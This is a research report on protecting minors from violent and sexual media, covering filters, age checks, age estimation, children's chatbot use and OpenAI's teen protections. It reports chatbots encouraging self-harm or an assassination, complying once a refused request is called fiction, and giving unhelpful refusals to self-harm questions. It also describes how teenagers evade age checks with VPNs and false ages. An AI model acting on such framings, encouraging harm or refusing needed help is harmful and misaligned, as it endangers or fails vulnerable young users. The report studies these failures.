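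American shops have no legal duty to follow the game ratings, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested whether they did. Between April and June 2012, it sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to chain stores and cinemas across the country. Only 13 percent managed to buy a game rated M, for ages 17 and over, compared with 24 percent for tickets to R-rated films, 30 percent for R-rated DVDs and 47 percent for CDs with a warning about explicit lyrics. In earlier FTC tests, 69 percent of the young shoppers managed to buy an M-rated game in 2003, and 42 percent did in a later round.

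The retailer Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy them. So a store's own procedures seem to matter a great deal, even where no law applies.

But children can still get a game after a store refuses to sell it to them. Games rated for players 17 and older were already common favorites among the children in the *Minecraft* experiment. Parents buy such games, older brothers own them, and children can download them without going through a cashier.

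A rating can also make children want the thing it restricts. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) had 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 read descriptions of invented games with age or content labels and rate how much they wanted to play each one, according to HealthDay. Children of all ages preferred games with stricter age labels, and labels warning of violence also made games more attractive, especially to boys. The attraction was stronger in children who tend to do the opposite of what they are told, according to Fox News' *Study: Kids Drawn to Restricted Video Games*.

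Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect. But a boy who likes violent games also learns from the label which ones to ask for, and he might want them just as much if nobody forbade them. The experiment also measured only how much participants wanted to play the games, not whether they played them. If shops and parents act on a label, it could reduce how many children play a game even if it makes the game more tempting.

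If a chatbot writes a knife fight for a 14-year-old and leaves out the wounds without saying so, the child sees no label. If it says the scene is for adults only, it may create the same temptation as an 18 rating.

Parents can also set rules about media or talk with their children about what they have seen. Collier, Coyne and colleagues pooled 57 studies of these approaches in *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (2016) and found only small associations with children's media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behavior. Even these small associations are hard to interpret. Parents may make strict rules because a child is already in trouble, which would make the rules look useless, or because the family is already orderly, which would make them look effective.

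### Filters at home

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash asked how many households would have to use a filter to keep one more adolescent from seeing sexual material. They decided that if it took more than ten, the effect would be too small to matter in practice.

Their first study used interviews from 2010 with 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, in 25 European countries. About 23 percent of the children without a filter had seen sexual images or video online in the past year, compared with 16 percent of those with one. On those figures, about 15 households would need to use a filter to protect one child. For violent pornography, which few of the children had seen, the number was 77.

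Even that modest benefit is probably overstated, because the comparison didn't adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds used filters about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely as 11-year-olds to have seen sexual material. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the age difference alone would account for about 3 of the 7 points.

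The second study was preregistered and covered 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. Thirty-nine percent had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents reported using a filter. Fourteen percent of adolescents with filters had seen violent pornography, compared with 7 percent of those without.

Filters presumably don't lead teenagers to violent pornography. More likely, some parents install one after finding something on a phone, which would also hide any protection that filters give. Przybylski and Nash therefore overstated the result when they called it conclusive evidence that filters don't work. The sample was large enough to make a 10-point benefit unlikely if the two groups of families were otherwise alike, but a 6-point benefit would still fit the data. They were right to ask for randomized trials.

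### What a stricter setting blocks

The best test of overblocking dates from 2002. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated a teenager by running 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tried to open the sites through seven filters, each at two or three levels of strictness. Six of the filters were common in schools and libraries, and one was made for homes.

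| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

In this sample, going from the moderate to the strictest setting would block about 5 more pornographic sites and about 470 more health sites. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded averages and not every product had all three settings. The choice of product made much less difference than the choice of setting.

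The least restrictive filter setting targeted only pornography, and the stricter ones presumably added whole categories, such as drugs or sex education, rather than only judging pages more strictly. A developer can make the same mistake with a chatbot by widening a rule from "no sexual scenes" to "no sexual topics", which would stop very few additional scenes.

Overblocking was also worse than average for teenagers looking for information about sexuality, such as a gay 15-year-old who can't ask anyone at home. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites that came up for some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked between 20 and 27 percent for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", according to PBS (2002).

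Filters have improved since then, and a language model can tell a question about condoms from a sex scene far better than a list of forbidden words can. But Tutor (2025) writes in *Parents' Survey*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that filters still let obscene material through and block information on medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

### Do people keep the default?

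A default matters only if people leave it alone, and outside children's media they often do. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed when they had to opt in, while 82 percent stayed donors when they were enrolled unless they opted out. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues put the average effect of defaults at *d* = 0.68, though it varied widely between settings. For comparison, Anderson and colleagues' 2010 estimate of the effect of violent games, the highest of the main estimates, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4.

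The British filters are a less encouraging example. By 2018, internet providers turned them on for new subscribers unless the customer objected, yet only 49 percent of parents in the British study said they used one. Presumably some had turned the filter off and some had older contracts, while others may have had a filter without knowing it. Misclassifying that last group would also make the study's comparison between homes with and without filters less reliable.

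KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reports that only one of the 20 school and library systems researchers asked in 2002 used the least restrictive filter setting. The other 19 used settings that blocked more harmless sites, but the test suggests these gave little extra protection from pornography.

Most people keep the default on a form they fill in once because they have no strong feelings about it. For a 16-year-old who badly wants a particular scene, the effect of a default depends on how hard it is to change and whether they can get the scene elsewhere.

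### Age checks on pornographic websites

The American age-check laws show what determined users do. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 devices or users between 2022 and 2024. They compared states where Pornhub, the largest pornographic site, had just blocked access with states where it hadn't. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest pornographic sites:

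- 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and never restricted access
- 30 continued on restricted sites, apparently through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 stopped

Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure, because the records don't show whether someone used one. They saw that people in the affected states still spent time on blocked sites and attributed that time to VPNs. The records also leave out private browsing, where much of this viewing probably takes place.

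Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states instead of checking ages, so even adults willing to show a driver's license had no lawful way in. The study therefore measures how a block affected adults, and its panel included no minors' devices. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect clues about minors and found two that conflict. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might cut back less too. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children.

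Search data show the same pattern less precisely. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 percent, while searches for a large site that didn't comply were up 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47 percent in the week a law took effect and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so people who turn on a VPN drop out of their own state's figures, and some of the 51 percent fall may come from people who kept searching for the site through a VPN.

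Britain's age-check rules are national and the regulator enforces them, which seems to have helped. Traffic to popular pornographic sites fell sharply as soon as the checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025, while VPN use rose, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. A year later, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in six months. The ten biggest pornographic sites had all introduced checks, but almost half of the pornographic services that children visited had none, and children could find those through a search engine.

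In a survey described in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, only 5 percent of British children admitted to getting around the checks, and 16 percent thought they could. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past six months, though people also use VPNs for privacy or to watch foreign television.

Averages can mislead here too. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement* tracked children's devices and found that 8 percent of online 8- to 14-year-olds had visited a pornographic service. One child accounted for more than half of the total time spent on these services. A rule that deters many curious visitors may not help the child with the most serious problem.

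A VPN can get around American state laws by making the user appear to be in another state. It would be less useful against a chatbot's default if the company applied the same rule everywhere. A teenager whom one chatbot refuses could still try a less careful one.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, ten large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on these platforms fell from 52.4 percent just before the rule took effect to 42.1 percent about three months later.

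Most of those who kept their accounts did so with little effort. Half said the platform had not yet asked their age, 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18 percent said the platform had misjudged it. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, which the eSafety Commissioner treats as a possible unintended effect. If children hide their use to avoid losing an account, they may also be slower to tell a parent when something goes wrong.

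Smaller studies found less change. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. They also found no clear difference in social media use between adolescents just below 16 and those just above, who should be alike except that the rule covers only the younger ones.

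That comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Barnes and colleagues had planned for a sample of 450 to detect a 45-point gap in daily use. A simpler comparison in the same data favors the rule more, since daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the rule worked.

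The economist Christopher Roth and colleagues found that compliance with the rule fell from 27 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds in the spring of 2026 to 6 percent in June, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. On average, teenagers said they would quit only if about two-thirds of their peers did. Forty-five percent thought that those who quit were less popular, and 4 percent thought they were more popular. In its April working paper, *Why Bans Fail*, the team had predicted from these answers that compliance would probably shrink.

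The three groups of researchers asked about different things (accounts, use and compliance) in different age groups, so their percentages needn't match. All three found that most young users had stayed.

Content defaults may work better than social media age limits in one respect, because teenagers have less reason to get around them. Leaving Instagram cuts a 15-year-old off from friends, which gives even an obedient teenager a reason to cheat. Teenagers don't lose touch with friends when a chatbot won't play out a bloody stabbing.

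### How a service estimates age

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is to ask the user, which Ofcom doesn't accept as effective. Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* lists several methods that Ofcom accepts for pornographic sites. A bank can confirm that a customer is over 18 without passing on a date of birth. Software can match a photo of an identity document to the user's face, or estimate age from the face alone. A mobile operator can report whether a phone number has content restrictions for children.

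Another approach, age inference, estimates someone's age from what they do on a service. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT works this way. Most users don't have to do anything, but Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the systems that social media companies use, and says these systems may have missed large numbers of children.

Companies and testers usually report the accuracy of facial age estimation as a mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age. The supplier Yoti reports an error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. In independent testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2024 that the average error on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. Most people in such photographs are adults, so NIST's figures aren't directly comparable with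 Yoti's. Australia's government-funded trial concluded in 2025 that age assurance was technically feasible, but that no single method suited every service.

An error of 1.3 years matters a great deal for someone close to 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, a 15-year-old would pass as 18 about 3 times in 100, and someone aged seventeen and a half nearly 40 times in 100.

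A service can reduce this by requiring an estimated age above the actual minimum, which Ofcom calls a challenge age. If it passes only people whose estimated age is at least 21, the seventeen-and-a-half-year-old gets through less than 2 times in 100. But if the error is the same for young adults, about nine in ten 19-year-olds also fail and have to prove their age some other way.

Credit cards and driver's licenses are little help in telling a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old, because few children have either. Griffiths (2026), writing for Ofcom in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, says that fewer methods are available for checking age at 16 than at 18. In 2024 Ofcom had seen little independent evidence that any technology could reliably sort children into age groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation*. A developer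 who sets different defaults for younger and older teenagers will therefore often put a child in the wrong group.

### Errors among 1,000 users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its age check flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults, and everyone flagged gets the restricted default. The system then restricts 90 minors and 45 adults (5 percent of 900) and misses 10 minors. A third of the restricted users are adults, even though the system classifies 95 percent of adults correctly.

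The company can move the threshold at which the system decides that someone is probably a minor. The other rows below show what happens if the system's scores follow bell curves of equal width for minors and adults:

| Threshold | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 73 | 27 | 9 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 180 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one restricts about 2 more adults for each additional minor caught, while going from the middle to the strict one restricts about 17. Only a better system can miss fewer minors and also restrict fewer adults.

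The share of users who are minors also matters. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the middle threshold would restrict 18 minors and 49 adults, so most restricted users would be adults even though the system was no less accurate.

The table counts every missed minor equally, but a facial estimate will mostly miss 17-year-olds and flag adults of 18 or 19. Age inference might instead give the adult default to a 12-year-old who writes like an adult, or the restricted default to a 40-year-old who asks for help with a child's homework.

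How much these errors matter depends on what the restricted default blocks. An adult who can't watch a gory fight scene until they show identification loses little, but losing access to health information is more serious. If each of the 135 users restricted at the middle threshold looked for one health page, a default that blocked as much as the strictest filters of 2002 would block the page for about 32 of them, and one that blocked as little as the mildest filters would block it for about 2.

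## What is known about minors and chatbots

A developer deciding what a restricted default should block needs to know what minors ask chatbots for and whether the replies harm them. Surveys and device records show fairly well what minors ask for, but research on harm has barely begun.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 67 percent had used a chatbot (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). The share was 58 percent at ages 9 to 12 and 77 percent at ages 16 and 17. Many users are therefore too young for ChatGPT's teen mode, which covers ages 13 to 17, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests, but the survey lists only foundations and individual donors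 as funders.

Surveys of 13- to 17-year-olds have found that similar shares have used chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 of them in the fall of 2025. Sixty-four percent had used chatbots and about 3 in 10 used them daily, Courthouse News reported. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 teenagers, 60 percent of whom had used one.

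The surveys differ much more on personal uses. In Pew's survey, 57 percent of teenagers had used chatbots to find information, 54 percent for schoolwork and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. In the Florida survey, 49 percent of chatbot users had used one for emotional or mental health support, and more than a third for romantic companionship. Pew's figures are shares of all teenagers and Florida's are shares of users, but 49 percent of the 60 percent who used chatbots is still about 30 percent of all teenagers, more than twice Pew's figure. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a figure in between, based on a narrower question about mental health advice and an older group, aged 12 to 21.

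A strict filter might block some of these questions. Eighteen percent of minors had sought sexual health information from a chatbot, according to Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* reports that 15 percent of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction had confided in a chatbot or asked it for guidance.

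Children also report bad experiences. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17 percent of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. In the Florida survey, 47 percent of users reported at least one of 13 kinds of harm, and between 13 and 19 percent said a chatbot had encouraged behavior such as illegal acts, risky activities or self-harm. Nobody checked these answers against the conversations. Boys were more likely to report every personal use and many of the harms. This difference could be real, or some boys may have exaggerated throughout the questionnaire.

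### Roleplay in keystroke records

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, avoided the problem of self-reports by analyzing what children typed. Their 3,363 participants had the parental monitoring app Aura on their phones or tablets, with an optional keyboard that recorded keystrokes. The researchers collected everything the children typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. They checked a language model's coding against 360 records coded by people, then used the model to sort the text into themes.

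An app-day is everything one child typed into one app on one day. Of 42,355 app-days, 62 percent included using AI as a tool, 15 percent violence, 15 percent sexual roleplay and 8 percent romantic roleplay. Of the children, 21 percent had typed something violent at least once and 16 percent had engaged in sexual roleplay.

A minority of heavy users accounted for much of the roleplay. The 544 children who engaged in sexual roleplay did so on about 12 app-days each, while half of all participants had 4 or fewer app-days of any kind.

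The researchers marked a whole day as violent if it contained even a single mention of a punch or a slap, so the 15 percent includes mild adventure stories as well as cruel ones. But during coding, they also saw high rates of explicit roleplay that was both sexual and violent.

Aura sells the monitoring app and employs several of the researchers. Its publicity has made the results sound more alarming. Aura (2025) announced that "just over a third of chats" turned violent, but that figure covered only companionship and roleplay, which made up 42 percent of use. The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI* gives the exact share as 37 percent. Since 37 percent of 42 percent is about 15.5 percent, the announced figure agrees with the later paper. Aura (2026) then described the 15 percent as a share of "conversations", although one app-day can contain several conversations.

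Aura also claimed that "violence powers engagement", because children typed the most words on days that included violence. But a day with 2,000 words has far more chances to include a violent phrase than a day with 50, so this pattern would appear even if violence did nothing to make children type more.

Violence appeared on 15 to 24 percent of app-days among children under 12 and on 6 to 8 percent among 16- and 17-year-olds. The gap may reflect a real difference in what they enjoy. It could also arise if parents of young children install monitoring mainly when they are already worried, while older teenagers switch to a device their parents can't see. Some of the recorded ages are also wrong, since eight users are listed as aged 1.

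Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because closely supervised children should behave more cautiously and can turn the keyboard off. But if worried parents are more likely to buy the app, the figures could be too high for children in general. The records also leave out the chatbots' replies, so they can't show whether the child or the chatbot introduced the violence.

The figures also predate some restrictions that Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, placed on minors. Teenagers were clearly part of its audience before then. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) found that half of the most engaged users in Character.AI's official Discord chat community were 13 to 17. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that, among the site's popular chatbots whose descriptions gave ages, about a fifth included a character aged 13 to 17,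 though users may not be the same age as the characters.

### Which older findings carry over?

A child who roleplays a fight with a chatbot writes part of the violence. Maheux and colleagues cite two studies of violent games as evidence that taking part increases aggressive thoughts and behavior more than watching does. Craig Anderson's testimony about television and games suggests the opposite. If taking part matters, roleplay should affect a child more than a short story with the same plot. The importance of that difference would depend on the size of the underlying effect. Doubling the average long-term correlation would take it past the skeptics' minimum, but doubling the figure from the studies that followed best practices most closely would leave it below every proposed minimum.

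The evidence on whether realism affects aggression is mixed. Anderson's example of Bugs Bunny cartoons suggests that it makes little difference, but the link between violent pornography and sexual aggression was stronger among men who thought pornography was realistic. A text scene has no pictures, but a character that answers sensibly may seem real in a different way, and the older research doesn't show whether that matters.

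Children may also identify with the character they play, though studies of sexualized game characters gave conflicting results. OpenAI's rule against first-person violent roleplay makes the most sense if "I stab him" affects a teenager more than "he stabs him." That is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

A chatbot writes stories on request, so children can get the scene they want. This makes the selection problem worse than it was for games. An angry 13-year-old who buys a shooting game gets much the same game as everyone else, but the same child can ask a chatbot for a scene about a particular classmate. A correlation between violent chats and aggression would therefore be even weaker evidence that the chats caused the aggression.

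The lack of a fixed text mainly makes exposure harder to measure. The Czech researchers could look up a violence rating for each game their participants named. Two children who name the same chatbot may have seen entirely different content, so a researcher would need their transcripts to know what either child saw.

Films and games have no close counterpart to a chatbot's personal replies. Maheux and colleagues worry that chatbots tend to agree with users and so may reinforce a harmful impulse. Personal replies could also help, since a chatbot can notice that a story has become cruel and ask the child about it. Media research gives no reason to expect one effect more than the other, because the effect depends on how the developer trains the chatbot.

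If the General Aggression Model is right about rehearsal, conversations that continue for months should matter. Yet Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer follow-ups. Evidence that harm builds gradually with chatbots comes mostly from clinical accounts and news reports. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. These harms differ from aggression, and such accounts can't show how common they are.

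A roleplay can also stop being fiction. In one conversation that parents and experts assessed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a chatbot played Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films. The young user asked it to drop the character's mask, and they then talked about fear, violence and feeling misunderstood. A user can just as easily go from a scene about a poisoning to asking for working instructions.

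The dispute over small correlations hardly matters for practical instructions. Even under the catalyst model, someone already set on violence may copy a method, so a chatbot that supplies one could make an attack more dangerous even if violent stories have never made anyone more aggressive.

### Studies of effects

As of late 2026, no published experiment or longitudinal study appears to have tested whether chatbot use makes minors more aggressive or changes their sexual attitudes. Maheux and colleagues measured no outcomes. Some longitudinal research has examined adolescents' well-being, but it concerns dependence on AI in general and doesn't separate violent or sexual roleplay from homework.

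Surveys provide only correlations. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. The organization acknowledges that this doesn't show whether either causes the other.

Most studies with stronger designs have been of adults. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. The assigned type of use had no overall effect on psychosocial outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use it, so random assignment doesn't help explain that result.

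*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted greater chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later feelings of connection. As in the Czech dispute over games, the conclusion depends on which measure the researchers trust.

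Reviewers have found the same gap. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* reports that the studies it covers described safety features but did not systematically measure harmful effects. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not estimated how much of this use chatbots cause in the population.

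### Lawsuits after a death or an attack

One of the best-documented cases involving a minor is the suicide of Adam Raine, whose family sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. His father testified before a US Senate subcommittee the next month. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites the complaint and the testimony. The parents allege that their teenage son's conversations with ChatGPT played a role in his death, and Character.AI faced a similar suit, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

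Saved conversations can be strong evidence in such a case because they show what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied and in what order. A single authentic transcript in which a chatbot gives dangerous help proves that its safeguards can fail. It may also show how, for example if the chatbot refused a request and then agreed when the user called it fiction. A complaint gives only one side's account, so a court needs the full record to judge whether the passages it quotes are typical of the conversation.

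A single case can't show how often such failures happen. If 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots and violent teenagers use them at the same rate, about 64 of every 100 teenagers who commit a serious assault will have used one, and investigators will find chat histories in many of these cases, even if chatbots have no effect. Court cases also leave out the conversations that calmed a teenager down, because people sue when something has gone terribly wrong.

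Causation is even harder to establish. Maheux and colleagues cite a BBC report about a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Such encouragement is a serious failure whatever its effect. But to know whether it caused him to act, we would have to know what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have acted anyway, or the chatbot might have turned a fantasy into a plan.

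An investigation could come closer to measuring frequency if it obtained records from many users instead of one. OpenAI already collects some of this information. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations that may involve planned violence and trained staff review them. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It warns that some risks become clear only over a long conversation. The post doesn't give the number of flagged conversations or police referrals, or say how many referrals proved justified.

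### Tests of child-appropriate answers

Researchers also test chatbots by sending them messages that a child might write. The early tests mostly gave higher scores for refusing. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) measured how well six models refused unsafe or inappropriate questions from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used separate tests for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17.

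In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal is a poor measure of safety. They point out that MinorBench treats asking what happens if someone drinks too much at a party as inappropriate, although this may be a sensible question for a teenager. They also interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as abuse and eating disorders. The practitioners wanted chatbots to find out more about the situation, explain the risks and help the child reach a trusted person. If a chatbot refuses, a child who was already reluctant to seek help can be left with nowhere to get it.

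Later tests score the quality of the answer. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Another language model scored each model's answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, age-appropriate language and emotional support. No model averaged more than 3.31 when nothing indicated that the user was a child, but every model averaged more than 3.8 when the instructions gave the child's age. A good score may therefore depend on the system having the child's age, which it often lacks. Arif and colleagues also found that, with no sign of a child, 84 percent of answers about self-harm were refusals that didn't give enough guidance. A test that rewarded only refusal could have counted those answers as safe.

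*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. Versions might differ in whether the teenager accepts a suggestion to talk to a parent. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots, and a second model judged the replies against 22 criteria.

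The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent with no special instructions and 24.9 percent when the instructions gave the user's age and safety rules. Failures to keep a romantic or sexual boundary fell from 26 to 5 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. When the teenager pushed back against a limit and the chatbot had no special instructions, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

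Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version, so an overall rate of 43 percent doesn't mean that 43 percent of conversations went wrong. With nine versions and an independent 5 percent chance of failure in each, a chatbot would fail in about 37 percent of scenarios. Comparing the two sets of instructions is more informative than either total.

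The automated judge is another source of error. It agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of the items they checked, but most of those items concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 items where clinicians scored a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Even a perfect judge would measure only how well a chatbot follows the criteria. No child reads the replies in these tests, and nobody checks whether children who receive high-scoring replies do better months later. The mix of scenarios also differs from that of real conversations, so a failure rate can't be converted into a number of harmed children. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which describes a test of chatbot safety for Chinese teenagers, states that its scores "do not establish suitability for unsupervised use by adolescents."

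The tests also leave out much of what a content default must cover. The three risk areas in SAFE-Teen are immediate danger, medical and therapeutic advice, and the user's relationship with the chatbot. A developer could get an excellent score and still not know how the chatbot handles a fictional knife fight, or whether role-playing one affects a 14-year-old.

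## The rules AI companies apply to teenagers, and tests of them

OpenAI has written rules for how ChatGPT should handle a fictional knife fight when the user is 14. Between December 2025 and October 2026, it released principles for users under 18, a teen version of ChatGPT and new limits on information about weapons. Outsiders have tested some of these protections, so readers can compare what the company promised with what its chatbot did.

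### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. They start from four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and to set clear expectations. Under the principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with topics such as self-harm, sexualized roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities and disordered eating.

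The rule on roleplay is stricter than "extra care". As quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, it requires ChatGPT to stay out of first-person sexual or violent roleplay, "even if it is non-graphic and non ...". For violence, the rule depends more on whether ChatGPT speaks as a character than on how graphic the scene is. ChatGPT may describe a duel between two pirates, but the rule, taken literally, bars it from playing one pirate while a 13-year-old plays the other, even if they fight with wooden swords.

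In August 2026 OpenAI added rules about how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. It is supposed to avoid romantic language, avoid making them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked for the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

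The document that contains these principles changed again on 29 October, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized it around five values and put more weight on the model's judgment in situations that its instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have reversed the roleplay rule, especially since it announced further limits for teenagers the next day. But Mowshowitz was looking for important changes across the whole document and could have missed a small change in the wording for under-18s.

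### A setting that a parent can change

OpenAI's help page *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence and gore; risky viral challenges; sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. Adults can turn it on. For teenagers it is on by default and locked, though a parent with a linked account may be able to change it. When ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older, the setting turns off automatically and the link to the parent ends.

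Because this is a single switch, a parent can't loosen just one restriction. Suppose a 17-year-old writes horror stories and has recovered from an eating disorder. Her parents might be happy for ChatGPT to help with the gore, but they would have to give up the extra caution about dieting as well. They would also have to decide without seeing her conversations, which parental controls don't show them.

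It is also unclear how much a parent can permit. This setting covers violent roleplay, but so do the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI lists with the rules that no user can override. According to the help page, other teen protections may still apply after a parent turns the setting off. ChatGPT may therefore still refuse to roleplay a dragon fight with a boy whose father turned the setting off to allow it.

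A teenager and a parent must both agree to link their accounts. A teenager whose parents never link an account keeps the strict setting until 18, so one who wants it loosened has a reason to ask for parental controls.

### Deciding who counts as a teenager

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the teen version on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it estimates belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The teen version, which is not a separate model, combines the content protections with tools for schoolwork, such as a Study Mode that gives hints instead of answers.

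Users get the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's machine learning model predicts that they are under 18. The model uses the account's age, when the person uses it, usage patterns, conversation topics and the person's stated age. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident about someone's age. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age through Persona, a verification company.

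*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since strengthened the system so that it keeps checking new signals. The company has not said how often the system misclassifies people. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI has also not promised to include error rates in the safety reports it plans to publish from early 2027. Without error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many teenagers the content rules reach.

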